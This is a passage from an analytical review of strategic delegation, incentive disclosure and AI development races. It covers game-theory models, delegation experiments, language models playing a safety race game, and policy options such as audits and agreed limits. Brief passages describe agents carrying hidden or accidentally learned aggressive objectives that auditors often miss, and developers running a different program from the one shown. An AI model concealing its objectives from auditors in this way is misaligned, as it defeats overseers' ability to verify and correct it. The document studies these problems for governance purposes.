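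However, selfish people exploit the constraint. In the population with a third of conditional cooperators, selfish people earn 1.8 on average and conditional cooperators earn 1.16, not counting the extra value conditional cooperators place on cooperation. In Ao and Wu's model, as in the earlier work on how preferences evolve, types that earn more become more common, so the share of conditional cooperators falls towards a sixth and use of the moral AI falls to zero.

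Tennenholtz's program avoids this because it cooperates only with its own copy. Ao and Wu find something similar when people can refuse to deal with an opponent after seeing its AI. In one equilibrium, everyone uses the moral AI, refuses anyone who does not, and earns 3, although other equilibria still favour selfish people. Unconditional restraint can also help when it makes a rival relax, as it did for the underdog in the unequal contest. But Ao and Wu's selfish players defect whatever they see, so a developer facing such a rival would need a program that can retaliate.

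The evolutionary part of the model applies only loosely to AI developers, because it describes large populations of randomly matched people. The model's assumption about visibility is also optimistic. Ao and Wu cite an emerging protocol in which agents present a card stating their provider, version and capabilities, but they note that the card does not certify what the agent cannot do.

### Whether the code shown is the code that runs

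In Tennenholtz's model, the shared computer runs the programs that the players submitted, so each program is certain to be the one its opponent read. AI developers run their agents on machines they control, so a developer could show its rival the program that makes 7.5 against its copy and then run one that makes more. It would gain up to 14.1, as much as the owner that secretly dropped its announced discount.

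Repetition can deter this kind of cheating without access to code. Suppose the rival sees the developer's output after each round and responds to cheating by making 10 from then on. By cheating, the developer gains 14.1 once and loses 12.5 in every later round. It therefore keeps its word if there is at least a 53% chance of another round after each one. Tennenholtz observed that his programs extend the logic of repeated games to games played only once.

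Two developers that sell similar services year after year could sustain restraint in this way if they could see each other's outputs. If the race ends with one decisive discovery, there may be no later round to respond in, so the developers would have to verify beforehand which program each would run. They could submit their agents to a computer that neither controls, but research agents need their developer's data, tools and computing power, and few developers would put those on a machine shared with a rival.

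## What experiments show about commitment and racing

Strategic delegation benefits a principal only if rivals back down when they face an aggressive agent, and principals will use it only if they expect rivals to do so. Economists have tested both assumptions in laboratory experiments with students, mostly using contracts that everyone could see. In 2026, researchers also had people and language models play a simplified AI race, but no player chose an incentive contract for an agent.

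### Owners who avoided the sales bonus

*Strategic delegation in experimental markets* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2004) tested Fershtman and Judd's theory on 72 students in Berlin. The market was the earlier two-firm output example with every quantity doubled. Half the students were owners and half were managers, and each pair stayed together for 15 simulated years. At the start of each year, each owner chose between a contract that rewarded profit and one that added a bonus of 12 for every unit sold. All four people in the market saw both contracts, and each manager then chose an output of 16, 20, 24 or 28.

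The experiment had three versions. In the first, the same two firms met throughout, and managers chose output four times a year. In the second, each firm met a new rival every year. The third was the same as the second, except that managers chose output only once a year. The theory predicts that every owner gives the bonus in all three versions.

| | Theory | Same rival | New rival, four choices a year | New rival, one choice a year |
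|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of owners' choices that gave the bonus | 100% | 17.8% | 16.1% | 26.7% |
| Output of a manager with the bonus, facing one without | 28 | 24.3 | 23.9 | 26.3 |
| Output of the manager without the bonus | 16 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 20.6 |
| Owner's profit when neither gives the bonus | 400 | 416 | 414 | 358 |
| Owner's profit from giving the bonus alone | 450 | 293 | 332 | 343 |

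Profits reported in the working-paper version, *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), show why owners avoided the bonus. An owner who gave it alone should have gained 50 but instead lost between 15 and 123. An owner whose rival gave the bonus also earned less by giving it too. Owners therefore no longer faced a prisoner's dilemma, and those who rewarded profit may have been acting in their own interest.

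The cause was the manager without the bonus, who was predicted to cut output to 16 but didn't. Huck and colleagues describe this as punishment and suggest that people dislike earning less than others enough to give up some of their own pay to prevent it. Self-interest explains part of it, though. Managers with the bonus were less aggressive than predicted, and against an output of 24, a manager without the bonus earned 42 points by making 20 but only 40 by making 16. Outputs of 21.5 and 23 were higher than self-interest would justify.

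Cooperation between owners is a weaker explanation for why they avoided the bonus. People usually cooperate less as an experiment goes on, which would have made the bonus more common, but it became rarer in the first two versions, and nobody chose it in the last five years of the second.

All the contracts were visible, so the experiment has no hidden condition for comparison, but its results can be compared with the theory, which predicts a total output of 48 with visible contracts and 40 with hidden ones. Average total output in the three versions, weighted by how often each pair of contracts occurred, was about 40.5, 39.4 and 44.7. In two of the three versions, visible contracts therefore produced roughly the output that the theory predicts for hidden ones. Whether rivals can see the contract matters much less if they will not back down.

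An AI agent trained only to maximise profit would have no reason to resent a rival's advantage, but a language model that had learned human attitudes to fairness might resist as the students did. Huck and colleagues suspect that the theory would predict behaviour more accurately if the firms' costs differed, because some inequality would then be unavoidable.

### Principals who chose any weight they liked

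In an experiment with 180 people at Tilburg University, Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, let each principal choose a weight between 0 and 2, a finer test than a choice between two contracts. The agent's payoff was that weight times its own principal's earnings, plus one minus the weight times the other principal's earnings. A weight of 1 rewarded the agent only for its own principal's earnings, a higher weight also rewarded it for reducing the rival's earnings, and a lower weight rewarded it for increasing them. The weight stayed fixed for three rounds, with a different opposing pair drawn at random each round, and all four players saw both weights before the agents acted.

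Some sessions used a game of strategic substitutes and others a game of strategic complements.

| | Weight predicted by theory | Average weight chosen | Best weight given how agents really responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 1.4 | 1.38 | 1.16 |
| Complements | 0.6 | 1.19 | 1.10 |

With substitutes, the average is almost exactly what the theory predicts, and principals earned less than they would have with faithful agents, according to the theory. The last column fits the theory less well. Raising a principal's weight by 1 increased its own agent's action by about 1.40 and reduced the rival agent's by only 0.11, whereas the paper's equilibrium formula, evaluated at the predicted weights, gives 1.24 and 0.36. Rivals therefore backed down less than a third as much as predicted, and principals distorted their agents' objectives more than twice as far as was worthwhile.

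With complements, principals made their agents aggressive when they should have made them gentle, as the owners did in the earlier price example. Potters and Yang point out that the agents were already more cooperative than their incentives implied, so principals gained little from encouraging cooperation.

This matters for hidden contracts because, in theory, principals distort an agent's objective only to influence a rival. If they do it partly because they like to win, or because they overestimate the effect on the rival, they may keep doing it when the contract is hidden. Hiding contracts would then reduce racing less than the output model predicts. Potters and Yang did not vary whether contracts were visible, and they list this as the first question for further work.

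Their review of earlier research includes a comparison from real companies. Bloomfield found in 2018 that in industries where firms compete on quantity, executives' pay depended more on revenue when there were fewer competitors. The pattern appeared only after companies had to disclose how they paid their executives, and it did not appear in industries where firms compete on price. This fits the idea that owners use sales incentives as commitments once rivals can see them. The evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide, because it isn't always clear how a real industry competes, and pay may shape competition as well as respond to it.

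### Delegates whose instructions nobody can check

Fershtman and Gneezy tested hidden delegation directly in an ultimatum game. In this game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder either accepts the division or refuses it, which leaves both with nothing. Purely selfish responders would accept almost any offer, but real ones often refuse low offers, and proposers usually expect this.

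Responders who used a delegate under a hidden contract got a smaller share than responders who played for themselves. Proposers thought that a delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. Koçkesen and Ok's bargaining example has an equilibrium based on the same belief, in which player 2 does better by hiring nobody. A developer that secretly made its agents aggressive would gain nothing from rivals who assumed that any hidden objective was mild.

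Proposers gained from using a delegate themselves, whether they had to use one or chose to. Commitment cannot explain this, because the delegate did not bind the proposer to anything. Huck and colleagues mention two possible reasons. A responder may hesitate to refuse an unfair offer when that would also hurt the delegate, and a third player may make the game feel more competitive, so that people bargain harder and accept less. The first reason would not apply if the delegate were an AI system with no pay to lose, but the second still might.

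People also lie about delegation when nobody can check. In the experiment in *Lying about Delegation* (2015), the proposer could let a third person decide the split, or decide alone and use that person as a scapegoat. The responder saw only a message from the proposer, which they could not verify. A significant share of proposers claimed to have delegated when they had made the decision themselves. These proposers lied about who had decided, whereas a developer would be more likely to lie about its agent's instructions.

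### Commitment through a noisy signal

Bagwell's theorem implies that a small chance of error in what the second mover sees should remove the whole advantage of moving first. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (working paper 1998, published 2000), Huck and Müller had people play a game much like Bagwell's example and varied how accurately the second mover saw the first move. Experienced players did not behave as the theorem predicts. The working paper reports some support for the mixed equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens defended, in which the first mover keeps most of the advantage.

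This is encouraging for a developer whose rivals can see its agents' objectives only through imperfect tests. It suggests that people treat an unexpected signal as information, whereas in Bagwell's equilibrium they would dismiss it as an error. But the players observed a simple action and knew how often the signal was wrong. A rival testing an AI agent has to infer an objective from many actions, and usually doesn't know how reliable the test is.

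### People in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up 338 people to play the Safe or Unsafe game described at the start, where Unsafe is the faster choice. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so the race lasts nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end wins a prize, and players who tie share it.

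*Humans Are More Diverse* uses the same game and gives the full payoffs. The prize is 100. In each round, a player who chooses Safe earns 1 if the other player also chooses Safe and 0.6 if the other chooses Unsafe. A player who chooses Unsafe earns 2.4 against Safe and 2 against Unsafe. At the end, the winner may suffer a setback and lose everything, including its round payoffs. The chance of a setback is a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe. The loser keeps its round payoffs and cannot suffer a setback.

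In a planned comparison of the two higher risks, the researchers found no difference in how often people chose Unsafe. Choices differed more from those in the 10% condition, but this difference was not statistically significant in the analysis of later rounds. People's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not planned to test, using 2,888 decisions from the second round onward. The clearest pattern was that people matched their rivals. In the fullest versions of the statistical model, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

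The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of a player's lead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the model left out the first-round choice. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe, the paper's coefficients imply a slight effect in the opposite direction.

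Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the pattern to fear of falling behind, but the payoffs alone could produce much of it. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright, faces a 10% chance of a setback, and has an expected payoff of 99.4. A second Unsafe choice would add another 10 percentage points of risk for an extra payoff of 1.4, so a player who is ahead has good reason to slow down. A player who is sure to lose gets 1.4 more per round from Unsafe than from Safe, with no risk.

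The same arithmetic explains why a high maximum risk did not stop people from choosing Unsafe. A single Unsafe choice puts little at risk even in the most dangerous condition, and a player who responds by also choosing Unsafe can restore the tie. Real developers may be less protected, since a company that loses a race can still suffer from an accident caused by its own haste.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of the game, in which strategies that earn more become more common. With strong selection, the most common strategy is to play Unsafe every time when the maximum risk is 10%, to start Unsafe and then copy the rival when it is 60%, and to start Safe and then copy the rival when it is 90%. The model reproduces the broad pattern in the data, but it fit best when selection was 200 times weaker than in the main version, so payoffs had little influence on which strategies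 spread.

If real developers match each other in this way, their actions are strategic complements. The results for firms that compete on price would then be the better guide, and a visible commitment to restraint could slow everyone down. But the experiment did not test commitments. The players acted for themselves rather than through agents, faced the same known payoffs, and saw their rival's move after each round. The researchers varied the maximum risk, and each player's position changed during play, but the visibility of incentives stayed the same.

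### Language models in the same race

The August 2026 study *Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven language models in this game, with two to five players per race. Each model chose without seeing the others' current choices, and a separate program calculated progress and payoffs.

People in the earlier experiment varied a good deal, and on average they responded to the rival's last move. The models had no common policy. Two models that chose Unsafe about equally often could respond quite differently to the level of risk, the rival's last move or their own position. In games with three to five players, adding competitors did not consistently make the models' play safer or riskier. The models' policies were often extreme and varied less than those of the human players.

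Some of this behaviour may reflect the models' confusion about the game. The researchers first tested whether each model could follow it, with 41 questions on the rules, the current state and the expected payoffs. A model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate what a choice was worth. Giving the models correct arithmetic or changing the required answer format could change their later choices, even though the game was the same. An agent's apparent aggression may therefore come from the wording of its task, and a rival that knew only the agent's objective would have trouble predicting its behaviour.

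Some prompts also gave each company's executive a personality. In one set, the executive believed that rival firms do better through mutual restraint, and in another, that each gains only at the other's expense. These personalities resemble instructions a developer might give an agent. But the study varied only the personality, and did not compare races where rivals could read the description with races where they could not. The findings are exploratory, and the paper limits them to the models, prompts and settings tested.

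Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, propose laboratory and online experiments on whether delegating to AI agents makes people more or less cooperative and honest. They also suggest varying how transparent the AI is in experiments with mixed groups of people and AI agents. Combining the two would come close to testing the effect of hidden incentives.

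### A direct test

A suitable experiment would have two principals in the standard contest, each choosing how much its agent values winning. In half the sessions, the prize would be worth 100 to both principals. In the other half, it would be worth 100 to the favourite and 20 to the underdog. Each principal could set its agent's value for winning anywhere up to 200, and could not change it afterwards.

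Visibility would have three levels. Both agents' values would be hidden, or public, or public with a known probability L. The prediction for the last case follows from the same steps as in the output example with a chance of being seen. If v is what the prize is really worth to a principal, its best choice of w for its agent satisfies

L(v − 2T)/S + (1 − L)(v − w)/(2w) = 0

where T is total effort and S is the sum of the two agents' values. If the left-hand side is still positive at 200, the principal chooses 200. This calculation is new, and it gives the following predictions.

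| | Hidden | Public with 90% probability | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort, equal rivals | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total effort, unequal rivals | 16.7 | 12.8 | 10 |
| Value given to the favourite's agent | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Value given to the underdog's agent | 20 | 13.6 | 10.5 |

A 50% chance of disclosure would be a poor choice for the middle level, because total effort between unequal rivals would be 16.4, too close to the result with hidden incentives to tell the two apart. The underdog gives up most of its restraint when there is a 50% chance that nobody will see it. In the output example, by contrast, a 50% chance of disclosure had about half the effect of full disclosure.

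Computer programs should play the agents at first, so that any departure from the predictions comes from the principals. When the values are hidden, each program would respond to the average effort of opposing agents in recent rounds. Principals would meet a new rival every round and would not see what each rival's agent did, because they could otherwise learn its value from its behaviour. They would also guess the rival's choice, with a small payment for accuracy. These guesses would show whether people assume that a hidden agent is mild, as Fershtman and Gneezy's proposers did.

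Players in the same session influence each other, so Potters and Yang counted each session as one observation and had only five for each treatment. Running five sessions of 16 principals for each of the test's six conditions would take 480 people. Later rounds could replace the programs first with human agents, to see whether they back down, and then with language models that had passed a comprehension test on the game.

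The underdogs' choices would be the most informative result. In theory, an underdog should visibly restrain its agent to about half of what the prize is worth. But the managers in Berlin refused to give way from a weak position, and the principals in Tilburg chose aggression where the theory predicted restraint. If underdogs also refuse to hold back, visible objectives will not calm an unequal race. And if principals of any kind raise their agents' values when nobody can see those values, they want something from aggression other than its effect on rivals.

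## Who gains from disclosing incentives

Real developers can often choose whether rivals see their agents' incentives, though most of the models so far treat this as given. A developer can publish its reward function and let an outsider check it, or say nothing. Its best choice depends on how it competes and, between unequal rivals, on whether it is the stronger one. Even when every developer chooses to disclose, the race may get fiercer.

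### Two owners decide whether to disclose

Suppose the two owners in the output example first decide whether to open their managers' contracts to inspection. This game is a new calculation, which assumes that inspection is accurate and that nobody can change a contract after it is inspected. An owner that hides its contract gives no discount, because a hidden discount would only cost it money. If only one owner discloses, it gives its best discount, 7.5, and if both disclose, each gives 6. The table lists the first owner's profit first.

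| | Second owner hides | Second owner discloses |
|---|---|---|
| First owner hides | 100, 100 | 56.25, 112.5 |
| First owner discloses | 112.5, 56.25 | 72, 72 |

Each owner earns more by disclosing its contract, whatever the other does. But when both disclose, each earns 28 less than if neither had, and total output rises from 20 to 24. Owners would therefore disclose voluntarily, and it would take a law to keep their contracts hidden.

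Letting the owners write the contracts first and decide afterwards whether to show them makes little difference. A rival that sees no contract will assume an ordinary one, so an owner that wants to intimidate the rival has to show the discount.

In the earlier price example, each owner again does best by disclosing, but this time both end up better off. An owner gains about 2.2 by disclosing alone and about 2.5 by disclosing when its rival already does.

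Baik and Lee (2020), in *Decisions of duopoly firms on sharing information on their delegation contracts*, study the same choice in markets with two firms. According to the University of Graz's page *Sharing Managerial Contract Information in a Vertically Related Market* (2022), recent research shows that owners in such markets always have an incentive to share this information, which agrees with the game above. The page also describes a paper by Michael Kopel and Eva Putz, who add a supplier and find that firms competing on quantity may then share only part of the information. Firms that share penalise their managers for sales, which leads the supplier to charge less.

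To see why, suppose each firm in the output example needs an input from a single supplier, which has no costs and sets a separate price for each firm. A manager with a discount will accept a higher input price, so if a firm discloses a discount of 2, the supplier charges it 1 more. Developers that buy chips from the same supplier might have a similar reason not to disclose how strongly their agents' incentives favor expansion. Kopel and Putz also find that compulsory sharing raises total welfare but leaves consumers worse off.

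### A law that opened managers' contracts

The owners in the disclosure game reveal incentives voluntarily, but few listed companies in the United States described their executives' incentives in detail before the law began requiring it in 2006. Bloomfield (2018), in *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay*, cites evidence that rivals would not have found voluntary disclosures credible enough.

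Repeated competition offers another explanation. In the disclosure game, an owner that discloses first gains 12.5 in that round but loses 28 in every later round if its rival then discloses too. Both owners therefore do better to stay silent if each round has at least a 31% chance of being followed by another.

In their first year of complying with the rule, about 10% of the firms in industries that compete on quantity adopted revenue-based pay for the first time. Only about 15% had used it before. More than 15% of the firms with above-median market shares adopted it, compared with less than 7% of the others. Bloomfield also found that firms that had to comply a year later made this change a year later.

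Rivals seem to have reacted as well. After the rule, but not before, a company's production costs were 2.6% lower when its rivals' reliance on revenue-based pay was one standard deviation higher. The later version of the study, *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment* (Bloomfield, 2021), reports that production spending rose overall and margins fell.

This is the best available evidence on compulsory disclosure of incentives, and it suggests that a law can make competition fiercer by making contracts believable. The link with pay is more convincing than the link with production, which Bloomfield calls descriptive. The study also uses three different methods to sort industries by how they compete, so mistakes in that step are less of a worry. A fall of 2.6% is real but modest, and customers presumably benefited from the lower margins. In a race to develop AI, the equivalent of higher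 production might be greater haste.

### The favourite and the underdog disagree

In the contest with paid delegates, where the favourite values the prize at 5 and the underdog at 1, Baik and Kim's formulas give the favourite an expected payoff of 2.82 when both contracts are visible and 2.67 when both are hidden. The underdog's expected payoff is 0.162 with visible contracts and 0.167 with hidden ones. The favourite gains from visibility because it widens the gap between the two delegates' bonuses. Baik and Kim therefore expect compulsory disclosure to help the favourite and its delegate and to harm the underdog and its delegate. But if the favourite values the prize more than about 9.5 times as much as the underdog does, the underdog also prefers visible contracts, because with hidden ones it would promise its delegate well over half of its small prize.

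Baik and Kim leave open whether the two sides would disclose voluntarily. We can answer this by applying their rule for choosing a visible bonus to a side that discloses and their rule for a hidden bonus to a side that does not. The calculations for one-sided disclosure are new. The table also covers the earlier contest between AI agents that need no pay, where an agent can value winning at no more than 10. Each cell lists the favourite's payoff first.

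| Whose contract is visible | Paid delegates | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.67, 0.167 | 3.47, 0.028 |
| Only the favourite's | 2.64, 0.146 | 3.72, 0.008 |
| Only the underdog's | 2.82, 0.183 | 4.05, 0.050 |
| Both | 2.82, 0.162 | 4.28, 0.025 |

With paid delegates, the favourite benefits from seeing the underdog's contract and gets almost nothing from showing its own. If only the favourite discloses, the underdog becomes less likely to win and promises its delegate 53% of the prize instead of 50%, which leaves the favourite slightly worse off. Whatever the favourite does, the underdog gains by disclosing, because it can then show restraint. Once the underdog has disclosed, the favourite's payoffs from disclosing and not disclosing differ by less than 0.001. Total effort is 0.282 if only the underdog discloses, 0.303 if both do, and 0.333 if neither does.

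*Do Rent-Seeking Groups Announce Their Sharing Rules?* (Baik and Lee, 2012) has a similar result in a related model, where two competing groups each decide whether to reveal how they would divide a prize among their members. In equilibrium, the groups never both reveal their rules. When they are unevenly matched, both are better off in the equilibrium where only the underdog reveals its rule.

The result changes if only one side has a delegate. Park and Lee (2020), in *Legal Contests with Unilateral Delegation*, find that a litigant who alone hires a lawyer prefers a visible contract, whether favourite or underdog. The other side has no lawyer whose contract it could adjust in response. An underdog's lawyer, however, prefers a hidden contract. Visibility raises total spending if the favourite has the lawyer and lowers it if the underdog does.

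With AI agents, each developer discloses its agent's incentives regardless of what the other does. Compared with secrecy, disclosure by both raises the favourite's payoff from 3.47 to 4.28 and lowers the underdog's by 0.003. Total effort falls from 0.833 to 0.5, so voluntary disclosure calms this race, as its supporters hope. The underdog discloses to look harmless, whereas both owners in the output example disclose to look fierce. A leading developer that campaigns for compulsory disclosure may be right that it would calm the race, but that developer would also gain the most.

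### Capability is a different secret

Developers also keep secret how good their technology is, and disclosing that can have quite different effects. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

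A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the teams' enmity. With an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, differences in capability matter more, so a team can gain relatively little by cutting safety.

The paper compares three conditions, in which teams know nobody's capability (including their own), only their own, or everyone's. The disaster risks below are for two teams and come from the paper's formulas.

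| Enmity and maximum capability | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each team then thinks it has an even chance of winning without cutting safety, so cutting it would risk a prize the team is already likely to get. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that real teams were close to this position because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Their argument fits today's frontier developers less well.

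When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the risks, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the winner takes risks whenever the second team is close behind. With a large µ, two teams are close much more often than both are weak, so public information is more dangerous. This can reverse when enmity is lower, as the last row shows and the paper points out.

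### When luck helps decide the winner

In that model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. A state whose score is ahead by k wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−mk)), where e here is the mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 95% chance when m is 6.

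When states learn each other's capabilities, a state that is far behind may compete less hard, but two close rivals may both drastically cut safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when leads are highly decisive, which in their main simulation means a decisiveness (m) above 6. Below that, public information is safer because close rivals gain little by cutting safety, while a weak state that cannot see its rival's capabilities still takes risks.

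The difference can be very small. With an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, as in that simulation, but no luck, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of 49.5% whether capability is public or private.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with arms races. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". American planners believed they were behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible information might have prevented this buildup. But when the Soviet Union did show its capability by launching Sputnik, the United States sped up its own satellite programme because it was close behind. These cases clarify the two effects but do not test the model, since many other things influenced both decisions.

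### Why the two kinds of information differ

In these models, capability is fixed before the race starts, so disclosing it informs rivals without changing it. But a developer chooses its incentive contract, and will choose a different one if it knows that rivals will see it.

In a new calculation based on Armstrong and colleagues' model, everyone knows that the leader is 0.2 ahead of the laggard, and enmity is 0.8. To overtake the leader, the laggard must choose a safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader chooses s, the laggard can get an expected payoff of just under s − 0.2 by winning, or 0.2s by letting the leader win, so it stays behind only if s is at most 0.25. The leader therefore chooses 0.25, which results in a 75% chance of disaster and expected payoffs of 0.25 for the leader and 0.05 for the laggard.

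Now suppose the laggard can visibly train its agent to have an enmity of only 0.2. The agent would get 0.8s by letting the leader win, so it stays behind even if the leader is perfectly safe. The risk of disaster falls to zero, the leader gets 1 and the laggard gets 0.2. This would not work with a hidden objective, because if the leader chose full safety, the laggard could secretly use a faithful agent, win with a safety level just under 0.8, and get almost 0.8 instead of 0.2.

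So in the same race, knowing that the laggard's agent is restrained removes the danger that comes from knowing that the capability gap is small. The calculation leaves out luck. A laggard with a real chance of winning might prefer a reckless agent, as in the earlier model where states could gain speed by giving up precautions.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that the effect of a capability gap depends on how adversarial the rivals are. When they are only moderately adversarial, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Highly adversarial rivals behave differently, so a developer that learns a rival's test scores still needs to know how much the rival's agents want to win.

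### Making developers publish

No existing law requires developers to publish their agents' reward functions, but a new one could. The best argument for such a law comes from the unequal contest, where visible contracts reduce total effort. The proposal depends on somebody being able to verify the published weights and notice any later retraining.

The strongest objection is that large firms adopted more aggressive incentives after the American pay rule. The same could happen in an AI race between several equal developers, as it did in the earlier contest between three or more equal firms.

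Supporters can reply that published contracts also make cooperation possible. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai showed that principals can use visible contracts to support any efficient outcome, provided that the contracts can depend on enough of what the other side does. But rivals would have to agree on which outcome to support, which is a lot to expect of them. Supporters can also reply that the public may need to know what AI agents are rewarded for, whatever the effect on competition. Publication is easier to defend when one developer is clearly ahead than when several are level.

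### Checking in confidence

An auditor could instead examine the objectives and report only to a regulator, who could then act on dangerous incentives without giving rivals anything to react to. The output example supports this approach, since each firm earns 100 and total output stays at 20 as long as neither can show its contract to the other. The approach depends on the auditor being competent and keeping the objectives secret.

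Confidentiality has a drawback in the unequal contest, because the underdog can no longer show restraint. The auditor could address this by publishing a ceiling at a developer's request, such as a statement that the developer's agent values winning at no more than a certain amount. An underdog would want such a certificate, but a favourite would not, because it wants to appear to value winning highly and a ceiling cannot prove that.

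With values of 5 and 1, the underdog would ask for a ceiling of about 0.56 and the favourite would keep its agent's objective hidden. Total effort would be 0.5, and both developers would do better than under secrecy, with payoffs of 4.05 and 0.050. In the output example, and in a contest between three or more equals, nobody would gain by asking for a ceiling, so objectives would stay hidden, which is the calmer outcome. The auditor would have to refuse certificates for agents that set prices, since firms could use the certificates to keep prices high.

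The hard part is proving a ceiling, because the auditor has to rule out aggression that the developer has hidden or that the agent has learned by accident. The experiments on planted objectives show that an investigator can easily miss something. An underdog that secretly switched to a faithful agent would raise its expected payoff from 0.050 to 0.108, but a fine could remove this temptation even if the audit were weak. If the auditor had a 35.5% chance of catching the switch, which was the success rate of the earlier chat-only investigator, a fine of about 0.16, or 16% of what the prize is worth to the underdog, would be enough. The audit would also have to continue after the certificate was issued.

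### Agreeing on limits

Developers could also agree that none of their agents will value sales, speed or winning more than the developer does. In the output example with visible contracts, this would raise each firm's profit from 72 to 100.

This limit is fairly easy to enforce because a firm that secretly breaks it loses profit. With a secret discount of 6, for example, it earns 91 instead of 100. Breaking the limit is profitable only if the rival can see the more aggressive contract, and then the rival can also see the breach. A stricter agreement that makes each firm produce only 7.5 is much harder to enforce, because a firm can gain 14.1 by secretly cheating. The easier limit still needs some checks, because some people in the delegation experiments seemed to want aggression for its own sake, and a firm may accept a lower profit if its rival loses even more.

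Competition authorities might object that rivals are agreeing to compete less. The objection is serious for the stricter agreement, which is effectively a cartel. The easier limit only restores ordinary competition, with a total output of 20 instead of the cartel's 15. A regulator could set the limit instead of the companies, and apply it only to agents that do research, where extra speed may be dangerous.

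Any limit also has to deal with developers that refuse to join. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a pledge that takes effect only when every competitor has signed, so nobody has to hold back alone. Signatories promise to give part of any enormous profits to good causes if they win the race. This narrows the gap between winning and losing, so even a perfectly faithful agent has less reason to cut safety.

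Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead, enmity is 0.8, and the winner gives half its profits to good causes. Suppose also that the developers consider losing that money to the causes 40% as bad as a disaster. By Bova and colleagues' formulas, the giving raises the leader's safety level from 0.25 to 0.4. The leader's expected payoff still rises, from 0.25 to 0.32, and the laggard's rises from 0.05 to 0.16.

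Bova and colleagues find that developers rarely want to leave the agreement after learning each other's capabilities, so it could survive the disclosure of who is ahead. Its weak point is whether the winner will pay after the race, when, as they acknowledge, the winner may be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

*The IAEA Solution* proposes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue a certain kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, so the exchange does not rely on a single payment at the end. The paper finds that this can sometimes enforce itself. The leader would still have to check that the laggard was complying, but it could presumably stop sharing if the laggard broke the agreement.
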